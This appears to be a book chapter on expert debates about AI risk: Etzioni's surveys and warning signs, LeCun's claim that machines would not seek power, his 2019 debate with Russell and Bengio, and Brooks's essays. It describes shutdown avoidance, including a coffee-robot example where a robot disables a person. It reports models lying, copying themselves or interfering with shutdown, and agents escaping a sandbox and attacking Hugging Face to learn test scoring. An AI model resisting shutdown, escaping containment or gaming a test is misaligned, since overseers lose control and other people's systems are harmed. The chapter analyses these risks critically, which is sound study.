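Dafoe and Russell wrote that Bostrom had asked the people who should really know. Only 29 of those people replied, so "more than half" could be as few as 15. About two thirds of the 170 answers came from people who had attended conferences that Müller and Bostrom had organized or hosted, some of them because they already took AGI seriously. Those answers raise the overall figures. The chapter's summary gives a chance of about one in three that superintelligence turns out bad or extremely bad, while the Greek researchers averaged 19 percent and the most-cited authors 21 percent.

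People who thought the questions silly may also have declined to answer. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who had criticized AI since the 1960s, refused to answer "such a biased questionnaire" and called it a waste of time. Müller and Bostrom tried to measure the effect by pressing 28 non-respondents by email, and got three more answers. The two most-cited authors among these expected high-level machine intelligence earlier than their group's median, which doesn't support the worry that the majority who had not replied expected it later. Müller and Bostrom acknowledge that three answers are too few to settle the matter.

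Etzioni's sample was better in some ways. The Fellows had clear professional standing, a neutral body contacted them, and 41 percent replied. That rate is high for the field; AI Impacts' *FAQ* mentions a larger survey of AI researchers with a response rate of 4 percent. But 113 Fellows did not answer, and nobody followed up with them. Etzioni's question also named Bostrom and used his term, a kind of wording Müller and Bostrom had avoided in case it biased the answers. A Fellow who disliked Bostrom's book could express that by choosing "never".

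Both surveys skewed toward older researchers. Fellows usually need a decade of achievement, and Müller and Bostrom describe the most-cited authors as senior and older than the average academic. Many had made their names before deep learning overtook other methods, and it isn't clear whether that made them too cautious about its prospects or usefully sceptical. AI Impacts describes another 2016 survey that did cover outcomes, in which machine learning researchers gave a 5 percent chance to results near human extinction.

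The larger surveys of the period therefore weaken the consensus claim. Most senior researchers thought superintelligence was decades away, and those asked about the outcome tended to give catastrophe a small but far from negligible chance.

### The case for studying a distant danger

Dafoe and Russell mainly objected that Etzioni had answered an argument Bostrom did not make. Bostrom wrote that it was no part of his book's argument that "we are on the threshold of a big breakthrough". He even thought the surveys' dates might be too early, writing that the medians "do not have enough probability mass on later arrival dates". He argued that a machine more intelligent than the people who set its objectives could have unpredictable and irreversible effects, and that preparation should start well in advance. Proof that superintelligence was 50 years away would not have refuted this.

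Dafoe and Russell cited Rutherford's "moonshine" remark, which Russell had also used in the 2015 research agenda, to show the danger of confident dismissals. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction less than 24 hours after Rutherford made the remark.

The story is a good warning against certainty, but a weak guide to timing. When Szilard had his idea in 1933, he did not know which element would make it work. Other scientists discovered the fission of uranium in 1938, and the first reactor ran in 1942. AI researchers in the 1960s made the opposite mistake when they expected human-level machines within a generation. Rutherford's mistake shows that a leading expert can be wrong about what is impossible. It gives reason to doubt the 20 Fellows who answered "never", but little reason to doubt the 54 who merely thought that superintelligence would take more than 25 years.

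### Do the warners forget the benefits?

Etzioni also argued that "doom-and-gloom predictions" often ignore what AI could do to prevent medical errors and car accidents. He had similarly written in 2014 that unjustified fears could lead people to constrain AI and lose advances that might save lives.

The charge of ignoring AI's benefits does not fit the leading figures who warned about its risks. Hawking and his co-authors wrote that success in creating AI would be "the biggest event in human history" before adding that it might be the last. Gates expected the early machines to be useful. Bostrom hoped that controlled AI would lead to "a compassionate and jubilant use of humanity's cosmic endowment". Musk mentioned no benefits in his remark about the demon, but he was selling cars that partly drove themselves.

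Dafoe and Russell answered with a comparison to nuclear power, arguing that an engineer who studies how a reactor might melt down isn't forgetting that electricity is useful. They wrote that it would be absurd to stop mentioning meltdowns or working to prevent them because reactors might one day produce very cheap power. They added that experience with Chernobyl, where a reactor exploded in 1986, makes it unwise to claim that a powerful technology carries no risks.

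This is a good answer about research, since studying how to control AI delays no medical treatment. It is a weaker answer to Etzioni's 2014 point, which was about constraining AI, because too much fear of a technology can also lead to deaths. For example, after the Fukushima accident Germany began closing its nuclear reactors and burned more coal than it otherwise would have. Stephen Jarvis and colleagues estimated in 2019 that the extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year.

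Whether AI's benefits outweigh the case for slowing it down depends on how much a slowdown would reduce the risk. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each year of delay leads to a million deaths because medical advances come later. If the slowdown cuts the chance of an accident that kills all eight billion people by one in a thousand, it saves eight million lives on average, which would justify a delay of up to eight years. If it cuts the chance by only one in 100,000, it saves 80,000 lives on average and justifies a delay of about a month. Etzioni thought the risk so remote that almost any constraint on AI would do more harm than good. In 2016, though, hardly any of the people whose warnings he was answering wanted to halt AI research.

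In 2016 Etzioni told an audience at TEDxSeattle that the picture of "evil AI" distracted from job losses and autonomous weapons, according to GeekWire. The following year, in the New York Times, he proposed three rules for AI, none of which depended on superintelligence. Under these rules, an AI system would be subject to the laws that apply to its human operator, and would have to disclose that it is not human and get the source's consent before releasing confidential information.

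### The apology

MIT Technology Review printed Etzioni's response, dated 2 November 2016, below Dafoe and Russell's reply. He listed three points on which he said he and his critics agreed.

Etzioni wrote that scientists should avoid personal attacks, and that he owed an apology on this point. His article had quoted an anonymous Fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. He said he should not have used the quotation and had not meant to endorse it. He had written to Bostrom, who accepted the apology.

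Etzioni also wrote that scientists should judge statements about the risk of AI by data, and that his article had offered "unique data on this topic". He did not address the main objection, that his data concerned dates. Nor did he mention Russell's answer, the missing question on threats, or the comparison with nuclear engineers. He did not withdraw the conclusion that few experts saw a threat. He wrote that the remaining differences were over "details" and the intricacies of the arguments, and that "time will tell".

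The last point of agreement was that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. Etzioni said a White House report had partly eased this concern. The agreement was limited, because Dafoe and Russell had complained that the media described the danger as a machine becoming conscious and malevolent, while Etzioni had complained about coverage that took the danger seriously.

FHI called Etzioni's response "constructive", and the apology was generous. But the response did not mention that the survey did not include the question in the headline.

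Etzioni was more candid about the long run in the Scientific American interview. On a "thousand-year horizon", he said, it was "absolutely" possible that AI would spell doom for humanity. He agreed with Hawking, Musk and Gates that this could happen eventually, but complained that the press left out the word "eventually" when it repeated their warnings. He put the risks "decades away if not centuries away". Russell's argument for preparation applies to a danger that may be only decades away, so by this point the two men disagreed mainly about priorities.

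### Canaries in the coal mine

In February 2020 Etzioni returned to the subject in an MIT Technology Review article on how to know if AI is about to destroy civilization. He proposed four warning signs, which he called canaries. Once one appeared, he wrote, people would still have "ample time" to design off-switches and decide what AI must never do. Until then, he considered Ng's comparison with overpopulation on Mars "entirely correct".

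Etzioni improved on the survey by saying in advance what would change his mind, which made the claim testable. Few people on either side had done this.

One canary was a substantive conversation on a rich topic, a limited version of the Turing test. Etzioni had told Amazon's assistant Alexa that his trophy didn't fit into his carry-on because it was too large, and asked what to do, but Alexa could not answer. His example came from the Winograd schemas, puzzles that require working out what a word such as "it" refers to. Specially trained language models had passed 90 percent on these puzzles in 2019, before his article appeared. In November 2022, less than three years after he named this canary, ChatGPT could hold the kind of conversation he described.

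Another was a self-driving car as good as a human driver. By 2026 Waymo was carrying paying passengers in several American cities with nobody at the wheel. Its own researchers reported in 2025 that across 56.7 million miles its cars had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the same areas. The cars have reached human-level safety where they operate, but they still drive only in areas the company has prepared, while a person can drive almost anywhere. Staff can also advise the cars remotely when they get stuck.

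The AI doctor had to interview patients, weigh complications and consult colleagues. In a 2025 experiment published in Nature, Google's program AMIE used text messages to question actors playing patients, and specialists rated it above primary-care doctors on 30 of 32 measures. The doctors were not used to working by text, and AMIE did no physical examinations. AI can therefore do much of the talking and diagnosing, at least in tests, while human doctors still do the physical work and take responsibility for the patient.

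Etzioni's remaining canary was a machine that formulates its own learning problems. He thought people did this whenever they decided to practise parallel parking and worked out what had gone wrong. *Absolute Zero* (2025), by Andrew Zhao and colleagues, described a language model that wrote its own programming exercises, favoured those that were neither too easy nor too hard for it, and improved by solving them. People had chosen the types of exercise and how to score them. By 2026 AI systems were also running experiments in AI research, though people still set the priorities. Machines have only partly reached this milestone, since no system decides for itself what is worth learning across the range of things a person does.

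*Response to Oren Etzioni*, a post on LessWrong, answered the article line by line. Its author agreed that most of the signs would mean human-level AI was near, but asked why people should wait for them before preparing, since signs that appear shortly before human-level AI can't also leave ample time. Writing as COVID-19 was starting to spread, the author compared waiting for the signs to funding a disease agency only after a local outbreak has started to spread.

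Etzioni excluded the full Turing test from his list because passing it would mean that human-level AI had "already arrived", and many computer scientists believed that superintelligence would follow quickly. A useful warning therefore had to come between the limited test and the full one. GPT-4.5 passed a five-minute version of the full test in 2025, about two and a half years after AI had passed the limited test. This did not mean that human-level AI had arrived, so Etzioni had more time than his reasoning allowed, but only because he had overrated the test.

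He also compared worrying about superintelligence to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should act as if God exists because the penalty for being wrong is infinite. He was right that infinite penalties can justify anything, including the opposite action, since one can imagine a god who punishes belief. But the comparison fails because Bostrom's case does not need a tiny probability. The most-cited authors had, on average, put the chance of catastrophe at 8 percent once human-level machines exist.

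### Etzioni in 2026

Etzioni left the Allen Institute in 2022 and later founded TrueMedia.org, a non-profit that detected political deepfakes. He is now professor emeritus at the University of Washington (Allen School, *Oren Etzioni, Professor Emeritus*). He still worries most about harms that are already visible. In *Bill Gates has the right diagnosis but the wrong prescription* (2026), he agrees with Gates that AI is displacing young workers first and shrinking the tax base that pays for the safety net, but rejects two of Gates's three remedies.

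In October he debated Max Tegmark in a video for the New York Post. Etzioni (2026) writes in *Where I agree with AI ‘doomer’ Max Tegmark* that they agreed companies cannot regulate themselves and AI systems should get only the access they need. Schlott, who moderated the debate, writes in *The Biggest AI Risk May Be the Rush to Regulate It* that both wanted regulation, and that Etzioni was "terrified" of what a democracy may do when fear leads it to regulate something it doesn't understand. "I worry more about human stupidity than about artificial intelligence", he told her. A few days later, Etzioni and Weld (2026) published a light-hearted glossary in *The colorful and cranky language of the AI era*. It included "P(doom)", slang for a person's estimate of the chance that AI ends in catastrophe.

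Etzioni and Tegmark disagreed about whether OpenAI's agents had gone rogue when they escaped their test environment that summer or people had made a mistake. Etzioni's remark about stupidity suggests he blames people. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the test was scored.

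Both descriptions can be true. People built a test environment that the agents could escape, and the agents chose a step nobody had asked for because it served their task. Etzioni had described the same kind of failure in 1994, when his disk-cleaning agent deleted the wrong files. His essay 20 years later was about machines that form a will of their own, but these agents did not need one to break into another company's computers. Restricting the agents' access, as Etzioni and Tegmark both recommend, would help under either description.

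## Yann LeCun on why machines would not seek power

Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, agreed with Oren Etzioni that a machine can be intelligent without having a will of its own. He argued that people want power and survival because evolution gave them those desires, and that machines, which did not evolve, will want neither unless an engineer builds the desire in. He told Popular Science in January 2015 that intelligence and autonomy were different things, and he was still defending much the same position in October 2026.

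### LeCun in the press, 2015–2017

In February 2015 LeCun told IEEE Spectrum, an engineering magazine, that progress which looks exponential is often the early part of an S-shaped curve, which flattens when it meets physical, economic or social limits. This objection to Hawking's picture of a machine that improves itself ever faster concerns the pace of AI, not a machine's goals.

Later that year, LeCun discussed AI's goals in an e-mail interview with Business Insider, *Here's what Facebook's artificial intelligence expert thinks about the technology's future*. He expected many AIs to have emotions of a sort, which he described as the effect of basic drives and the anticipation of reward. But he saw no reason for them to have self-preservation instincts or jealousy, and thought engineers could give them altruism instead. "AIs will not have these destructive 'emotions' unless we build these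 emotions into them", he wrote. He said it was very difficult to predict when human-level AI would come because researchers had "no idea" what obstacles remained, though he thought an assistant like the one in the film *Her* was decades away.

In February 2016 LeCun made his best-known comparison in a Facebook post, which Muehlhauser (2016) copied in full in *Reply to LeCun on AI safety*. LeCun wrote that an AI takeover was extremely unlikely and that any risk of one was at least a few decades away. He argued that engineers would have to make many stupid mistakes and disregard safety, as if they were building a car with no safety belts, no brakes and a 1,000-horsepower engine that nobody can turn off. In a post that he labelled as not really serious, he added that if someone did build a malevolent general AI, others could build a narrow one whose only skill was destroying it, and that the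 narrow AI would win because it had nothing else to do.

In 2017, LeCun spoke mostly about when advanced AI would arrive. The Wall Street Journal's *Facebook AI Chief Yann LeCun Says Machines Are Decades Away* (Castellanos, 2017) covers a speech he gave in New York that April, in which he said researchers were still far from human-level AI and further from superhuman AI. According to OODA Loop, he added that nobody had to worry about "some secretive company coming up with a solution in five years". Five years later, no company had done so. In October he complained to The Verge that articles about AI always used to carry a picture of the Terminator. The A.V. Club's *Facebook's AI head wants us to stop worrying about Terminators* quotes him as saying that in general intelligence "we're not even close to a rat", and that there was no danger in the immediate or even medium term.

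LeCun's estimate of "decades" is much shorter than Andrew Ng's hundreds of years, and too short to count against Russell's point about lead time. LeCun did not need a longer estimate because his claim about goals, if correct, holds whenever the machine arrives.

### The argument from evolution

LeCun set out the claim that machines would not seek power most fully in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, written with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and published on Scientific American's blog network on 26 September 2019. They gave no date for human-level AI, and their argument did not depend on one. They even imagined a third world war fought by armies of superintelligent robots, but thought those robots would still be under human command.

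They define intelligence as the ability to acquire and apply knowledge and skills in pursuit of a goal, and argue that it does not supply the goal. In animals, natural selection did. Creatures that tried to survive and reproduce left more descendants, so those aims became instincts. Among our primate ancestors, intelligence also helped individuals gain social dominance. People therefore tend to think that intelligence and the wish to dominate go together. AI systems have not been through natural selection and did not need a survival instinct, so the systems' intelligence "can serve whatever goals we set for it".

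LeCun and Zador cited elephants as part of their evidence. Females live in cooperative groups without clear dominance hierarchies, while males often fight for dominance because only the strongest can mate. Since both sexes are intelligent, LeCun and Zador concluded that the search for dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence.

This is good evidence that intelligence alone doesn't make an animal want to rule others. It doesn't show whether intelligence alone would make an animal want to survive, because elephants and every other animal anyone could study evolved to avoid death. The definition of intelligence is close to Bostrom's, and the claim that it can serve any goal is nearly his orthogonality thesis. LeCun found this reassuring because people would choose the goal, whereas Bostrom was alarmed that they might choose it badly.

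Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* cites Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics as an example of a well-chosen rule. The law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to allow one to come to harm. Many of Asimov's stories are about how such laws go wrong. In "The Evitable Conflict", machines that must not let humanity come to harm have quietly taken charge of the world economy.

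### Fetching the coffee

LeCun's critics accept that nobody will build in a survival instinct. They argue that a capable machine would still protect itself and gather resources because both would help it achieve nearly any objective, an idea Bostrom called instrumental convergence.

Yann LeCun told the BBC that robots would lack human drives such as hunger and self-preservation. In Vanity Fair's *Elon Musk’s billion-dollar crusade to stop the AI apocalypse* (March 2017), Stuart Russell called the claim about self-preservation "simply and mathematically false", because a robot told to fetch coffee "can't fetch the coffee if it's dead".

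In a version with invented numbers, the robot earns one point for delivering the coffee and nothing otherwise. There is a 2 percent chance that a person will switch it off on the way. It can leave at once or first make sure that nobody interferes.

| What the robot does first | Chance of coffee | Score with no safeguard | Score with a 10-point penalty for harming anyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 98% | 0.98 | 0.98 |
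| Disables the person | 100% | 1.00 | −9.00 |
| Locks the person out of the kitchen | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With no safeguard, the robot gets rid of the interference because doing so gains it 0.02 points, though it feels nothing about the person or about being switched off. With the penalty, it no longer harms anyone, as LeCun would hope, but it now locks the door, which the designers had not thought to forbid. It will leave its off switch alone only if every way of protecting the switch loses it more than 0.02 points. An engineer can arrange that for a robot with three options, but it is much harder for a machine that can find options the engineer hasn't thought of.

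In 2021, Alex Turner and colleagues proved more generally that in many simple decision problems, the best plan for most possible objectives avoids shutdown and keeps options open. The intuition is that if a machine can end up in ten situations and only one of them is "switched off", an objective chosen at random will rank that one highest only a tenth of the time. Engineers do not choose objectives at random, so the theorem does not establish how likely a real machine is to resist shutdown. It does show that a designer cannot assume that a machine will be indifferent to it.

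Muehlhauser, who had run MIRI, had made the same general point in 2016. He agreed with LeCun, as Bostrom did, that the danger was probably decades away. But he objected that LeCun wrote about a malevolent machine, when nobody Muehlhauser knew was worried about malevolence. He quoted Russell's observation that a system which optimizes some of the quantities under its control will often push the rest to extreme values. For instance, a car whose only objective is a quick journey will drive as fast as its engine allows, because its objective doesn't include its passengers' safety.

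In a 2019 episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, LeCun described HAL, the murderous computer in the film *2001*, as a case of value misalignment, meaning that its makers had given it an objective without the necessary constraints. He thought the remedy resembled the laws people use to constrain one another.

### The exchange of October 2019

When LeCun posted the Scientific American essay on Facebook, a reader named Elliot Olds said he had never seen LeCun directly address the argument that machines would seek power as a means to their goals. Russell joined in, Bengio then asked LeCun for his answer, and several researchers debated it publicly over the following days. Ben Pace copied their comments to LessWrong as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, and The Next Web covered the debate on 10 October 2019 in *Why Facebook’s AI guru isn’t scared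 of killer robots*.

LeCun gave five answers to the coffee example. Once the robot has delivered the coffee, it has no reason to preserve itself, so its owner can turn it off. Only someone "unbelievably stupid" would give a superintelligent machine an open-ended objective without safeguards, and only someone rather incompetent would leave out a way of adding new safeguards later. Even a superintelligent machine is physically vulnerable, just as people are vulnerable to viruses, which have no intelligence. A second machine designed solely to neutralize the first will win every time if it has similar computing resources.

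The first answer is a useful design principle. A robot with a short task has little to gain from a long plan, so short tasks are safer. But the principle doesn't address what the robot does on the way to the kitchen, or Olds's own example of a machine told to make as much money as possible on the stock market, a task that never ends.

The last answer was a proposal LeCun had described as not really serious in 2016, but this time he gave it without that qualification. His reason was that specialized machines always beat general ones. That had been a fair rule for most of AI's history, but it was already doubtful that it always held. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero, which used one learning method for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, had beaten a leading chess program that contained decades of chess-specific engineering. The defender may also be at a disadvantage, since an attacker needs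 only one route that the defender has failed to block.

Zador objected to Russell's assumption that disabling the human is the best plan. He argued that a robot that kills people risks retaliation unless it is omnipotent, and that an omnipotent robot has countless other ways to survive, such as putting an impenetrable force field around its off switch. The point about retaliation is sound, and in the table it would be a penalty larger than 0.02. But Russell answered that he was also trying to avoid a robot that nobody can switch off.

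LeCun again used cars as a comparison. He said that Russell's argument was like saying that cars without brakes will kill people, and asked, "why would we be so stupid as to not include brakes?" Francesca Rossi, an AI researcher at IBM, similarly asked why people would build machines that don't share our values, though she added that aligning them was not easy. Russell replied that people were building such machines all the time. He gave the example of social media companies, which had set their systems to maximize clicks, and the systems had done so. Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute added that there would be too many exceptions for designers to write down, and that companies would have strong reasons to sell a system before they had got it right.

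### Would engineers notice in time?

LeCun and Russell both cited Facebook in support of their positions. LeCun pointed out that the company had stopped maximizing clicks several years earlier and had stopped using time spent on the site as a criterion about two years earlier. He thought this was ordinary engineering, in which people correct bad side effects as they emerge. Russell said that Facebook's engineers were not stupid, yet they had given the wrong objective to a system that reached billions of people.

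Both were right about the case. The company could correct the objective, but only after the system had pursued the wrong one for years. The software had no information that engineers might change it and no means of stopping them. The coffee argument is about a machine that has both the information and the means. With such a machine, LeCun's mechanism for adding safeguards later works only if the machine does not stop people from using it.

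LeCun seems to have seen that this was the real disagreement. He thought he and Russell both accepted that nobody can predict all the consequences of a fixed set of incentives, so people must be able to change a machine's objectives and must do so whenever bad effects appear. He suggested that they differed over the risk of accidentally building a system powerful enough to threaten humanity, with a bad objective that people somehow could not modify. His essay had said that machines would not seek power unless someone built in the desire, but he ended with the narrower claim that engineers would catch the problem if machines did seek it.

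The history of engineering gives LeCun some support. Cars and aircraft became very safe because people studied failures and fixed their causes. In 2016 he had treated a car without safety belts as an absurd design, though in 2019 he reminded Russell that early cars had no seat belts and that early jetliners lost wings. But in these examples engineers made the fixes after people had died, which is a tolerable way to learn only if the first failure is small.

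Bengio, then much less alarmed about AI than he later became, wrote that as machines and organisations become more powerful, they can more easily exploit flaws in their objectives, and each flaw does more damage, which may leave little time to react. He guessed that LeCun and Zador would be satisfied with a 99.9 percent chance of solving the problem, while Russell would not. LeCun never endorsed that figure, which would be poor by the standards of the industries he compared AI to. Airlines run about 100,000 flights a day, so a 99.9 percent success rate would mean about 100 crashes daily.

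LeCun also suggested that people could build AI systems to set the objectives of other, equally powerful ones, somewhat like the critic in a generative adversarial network. In these networks, one program produces images and the critic learns to tell them from real ones. Bengio, whose laboratory had invented the method, answered that learned critics tend to be biased, and that if the critic stops learning, the other program settles on whatever output the critic rates highest. He thought the problem needed more research and that it was not too early to start.

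LeCun said that until someone had a design for an autonomous intelligent machine, the debate amounted to "arguing about the sex of angels". He noted, largely correctly, that engineers trained the AI systems of 2019 in advance and that the systems then carried out their task without regard to the objective. Russell replied that the argument applies to any system that optimizes a fixed objective, however it works inside. He made the same point in print that month, writing that the machine would have such drives anyway, as subgoals of whatever objective people gave it.

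A later reviewer of the exchange, in *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun*, usually agreed with Russell and Bengio but thought LeCun and Zador sometimes made good points. The reviewer found confusion on all sides and doubted that anyone had significantly changed their mind.

### LeCun since 2023

LeCun kept his view when Hinton and Bengio changed theirs. In June 2023 he told reporters in Paris that the idea that AI gravely threatened humanity was "preposterously ridiculous", according to Fortune (2023). He had no doubt that machines would eventually outsmart people, but he thought it would take many years. He called the fear of a takeover "a projection of human nature on machines" and said the machines would still run in a data center with an off switch. If people realized that a machine wasn't safe, he said, "you just don't build it". This assumes that they can tell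 beforehand and that nobody else builds it. CoinGeek's *Fear of AI becoming threat to humanity is preposterous* reports that he told the Financial Times in October that intelligence has nothing to do with a desire to dominate, even among humans.

In experiments since 2024, several leading models have sometimes lied, copied themselves or interfered with their own shutdown when this helped them finish a task or avoid replacement. Nobody had built in a wish to survive, though the researchers had usually staged the situation. These results count against LeCun's claim that such behaviours appear only if engineers put them there, but they don't show that Russell's explanation is right. Language models learn from text by people, who do have a survival instinct, and from a great deal of science fiction, so a model may be imitating what it has read. Neither side discussed that possibility in 2019.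 It also weakens LeCun's argument, because a machine can pick up the habits of evolved creatures without having evolved itself.

Readers have reasons to treat the reports with care. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) observes that AI companies volunteer these accounts, and suggests that a frightening product is "the best advertising money can’t buy". LeCun also distrusts the alarm, but De Agostini (2026), in *Yann LeCun contro il CEO di Anthropic Dario Amodei*, reports that he considers talk of AI killing everyone the worst marketing campaign imaginable.

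Forlini (2026) interviewed LeCun for *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, which Fortune published on 1 October. According to De Agostini, LeCun said that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had done exactly what people told them to. He said that the sandboxes meant to contain them were full of holes, that the incident was totally preventable, and that several AI laboratories did not understand cybersecurity well enough.

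This reading is consistent with LeCun's old view that machines have no desires of their own. But Russell never said they needed desires to be dangerous, and his central example is a machine that causes harm while doing what someone asked. LeCun's diagnosis is also hard to reconcile with his question about the brakes. In 2019 he thought only very stupid or incompetent people would leave out the safeguards, but by his own account some of the world's best-funded laboratories have now built inadequate ones.

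LeCun told Fortune that he worried more about large companies using regulation to shut out smaller rivals than about extinction. He now runs a smaller rival, which gives him a commercial interest in the question, but he held his view of the danger for years before he started the company.

### World models and the path claim

LeCun left Meta, Facebook's parent company, after twelve years, seven of them as chief AI scientist. He is now executive chairman of Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs. In *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, Dina (2026) reports that LeCun says he left to build "world models" and that he considers large language models a dead end.

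LeCun gives his reasons in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a conversation with the Google executive James Manyika that begins with prediction. A language model can assign a probability to every possible next word because the number of words is finite. No one can do the same for every possible next frame of a video, because a frame contains endless detail that the earlier frames don't determine. LeCun wants a system to discard that detail and predict only what is predictable, as a physicist predicts the pressure of a gas without following each molecule. A world model of this kind would predict the state that would follow from the present state of the world and a possible action. A machine could then plan by searching for actions that lead to a specified goal.

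He also compares the data used to train a language model with what a young child sees. Kiến Thức's *"Bố già AI" bác bỏ khả năng AI thông minh* reports his estimate that a typical model trains on about 20 trillion tokens (fragments of words), or some 60 terabytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and, at two megabytes a second, has taken in roughly 100 terabytes through the eyes alone. The comparison shows how little of the available information text contains. It is weaker evidence that a machine needs the rest, because most of what the eyes take in is repetitive and children born blind become as intelligent as other people.

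LeCun told TIME (*Yann LeCun*) that people in the field, himself included, had not expected language models to work so well, but he did not think that larger models and more data would be enough. In an October 2024 interview, he said that language models lacked memory, reasoning and planning, and he called the idea that AI would soon threaten humanity "complete B.S.", according to TechSpot. A month earlier, OpenAI had released o1, which Bengio regards as the arrival of reasoning in these systems. In 2026, LeCun answered that programs which generate many candidate solutions and pick the best are "no longer pure LLMs", and that their search is still very primitive. The distinction is defensible, but it makes his claim about language models hard to test, because any language model that succeeds with an added component no longer counts against it.

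LeCun could be right about language models and still be wrong about power-seeking. His criticism of them concerns how machines will reach human-level intelligence, and he has "no question" that machines will some day match people in every domain. The argument about drives applies to any machine that does, whatever its design. It may apply more directly to the kind LeCun hopes to build than to a program that predicts words, because his would plan by searching for the best way to reach a target, like the machine in Russell's coffee example.

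In his 2024 lecture slides, *Objective-Driven AI*, LeCun called for systems that can reason and plan "yet are steerable and safe". He would build the safeguards into the objectives that the machine must satisfy. But his 2022 design for an autonomous machine also included built-in drives, among them rewards for influencing the world and for having a full supply of energy. The researcher Steven Byrnes argued in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* that several of these drives work directly against human control. In 2015 LeCun had seen no reason why anyone would build destructive drives into a machine, but some of the drives he proposed in 2022 for practical reasons, such as keeping a robot's battery charged, could become destructive.

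## Rodney Brooks's essays and dated predictions

Nobody can check forecasts as vague as LeCun's "decades" or Ng's "hundreds of years". Rodney Brooks was similarly vague in 2014, but on 1 January 2018 he published a list of dated predictions (Brooks, 2018), which he has scored publicly every January since. Etzioni's 2020 warning signs had no dates. According to the technology blogger Wladawsky-Berger (2025), Brooks directed MIT's AI laboratory from 1997 to 2003 and its successor until 2007, and started several robot companies. One of them, iRobot, makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner.

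### The 2014 essay

About two weeks after Musk's remark about the demon, Brooks posted an essay on the website of his company, Rethink Robotics. Robohub reprinted it as *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014). Brooks told readers to relax and called it a mistake to worry about malevolent AI "anytime in the next few hundred years". Motherboard, Vice's technology site, contrasted his view with Musk's and Hawking's and called the essay an "internet suplex", after the wrestling throw.

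Brooks argued that recent progress covered only a small part of intelligence. A machine using deep learning could tell whether a picture showed a cat, but it didn't know that cats are more like dogs than like salamanders, and it had no goals. To be a successful villain, a machine would need intentions, a deep enough understanding of people to outwit them, and hands or tools better than theirs. He thought the Roomba was perhaps the most purposeful robot in existence. When it detects dirt rattling in its suction system, it circles until the rattling stops, but it doesn't know that houses or people exist. He wrote that, with spectacular luck, AI would have the intentions of a lizard within 30 years.

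The Roomba shows how little robots understood in 2014. But a robot can misbehave without knowing about people, as Russell's dirt-dumping vacuum cleaner does. A machine also doesn't need hands if somebody will hire people to do the physical work for it. Brooks (2026) himself gives an example in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*. Waymo, Google's driverless taxi company, pays gig workers about $20 to shut a car door that a passenger has left open.

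Brooks gave less evidence for his dates than for his account of the technology. He cited a study by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala of 95 predictions of human-level AI, in which experts' forecasts looked no different from anyone else's. Brooks concluded that "no one knows, they just guess". That conclusion also applies to his own prediction, a few lines earlier, that an AI able to outwit people would most likely take centuries.

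### Musk, regulation and safety research

In July 2017 Musk told a meeting of American state governors that AI was a fundamental risk to civilization and that governments should regulate it before something went wrong. Brooks replied in a TechCrunch interview that the people who called AI an existential threat did not work in AI. This was the consensus claim again, and Russell was an obvious counterexample. Brooks also asked what behaviour Musk wanted a regulation to change. That was a fair question, and Musk's answer, that a regulator should begin by finding out what companies were doing, was only partial.

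In *Domo Arigato Mr. Roboto*, an essay from the same year, Brooks explained where his scepticism came from. After the 2011 tsunami, iRobot sent six robots to the Fukushima nuclear plant, where they opened doors and read dials in dangerously radioactive buildings. They could build maps and retrace their path if they lost contact, but people made most of the decisions. He added that the humanoid robots companies show on stage usually need about six people out of sight to run them. He objected to "scare mongering" about how powerful AI would soon be, and to talk of regulating it. He argued that no AI would understand what benevolent or malevolent meant "in the next few decades", so the worry should be about people who used AI maliciously. He did not object to research on the question as long as nobody expected it to matter soon.

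Brooks criticised safety researchers more harshly in 2018, but he also criticised a fellow sceptic. In *Bothersome Bystanders and Self Driving Cars*, he ridiculed a suggestion attributed to Ng that people should learn to behave predictably around self-driving cars. In another essay that year, he examined a San Francisco Bay Area institute, evidently MIRI, that worked on the mathematics of making advanced AI safe. He counted 93 papers, talks, chapters and reports from the institute since 2001. Thirty-six were only predictions of when such AI would arrive, and he found that nobody had used any of the other 57.

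Counting results is a sensible way to test the priority claim, and MIRI did badly. But Brooks tested only one institute, and by then researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind had developed the method of training on human preferences that was later used for ChatGPT.

### Errors in predicting AI

MIT Technology Review published Brooks's *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions* in October 2017. The essay listed seven common errors that he thought led people to fear things that were not going to happen, including an AI with alien values that tries to destroy humanity.

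One error is to infer general competence from a single performance. When someone says a photo shows people playing Frisbee in a park, we assume they also know roughly how far a Frisbee flies and whether anyone can eat one. A program that labelled the photo correctly in 2017 knew none of this. Chatbots that accept images have handled such questions since about 2023, but the inference is still unreliable, since a chatbot that writes a convincing legal brief may have invented the cases in it. The error was especially relevant to people who saw a program win at Go and imagined it plotting. People also make the opposite mistake when they see a machine fail at something easy and conclude that it can't do anything hard.

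Brooks calls another error "exponentialism", the assumption that rapid growth will continue. Between 2002 and 2007, the storage in a $400 iPod rose from 10 to 160 gigabytes. At that pace it would have reached 160,000 gigabytes by 2017, when the top iPhone had 256. Growth stopped once the device could hold any reasonable person's music. Brooks thought the success of deep learning was "an isolated event", 30 years in the making, and that no law determined when the next one would come.

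The iPod example shows that a trend can stop, but it doesn't help predict when. Language models came largely from enlarging the kind of network whose success Brooks had called isolated. In another example, from his own scorecard, Brooks admits that he did not foresee the growth in launches of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket, which averaged 38 percent a year for eight years.

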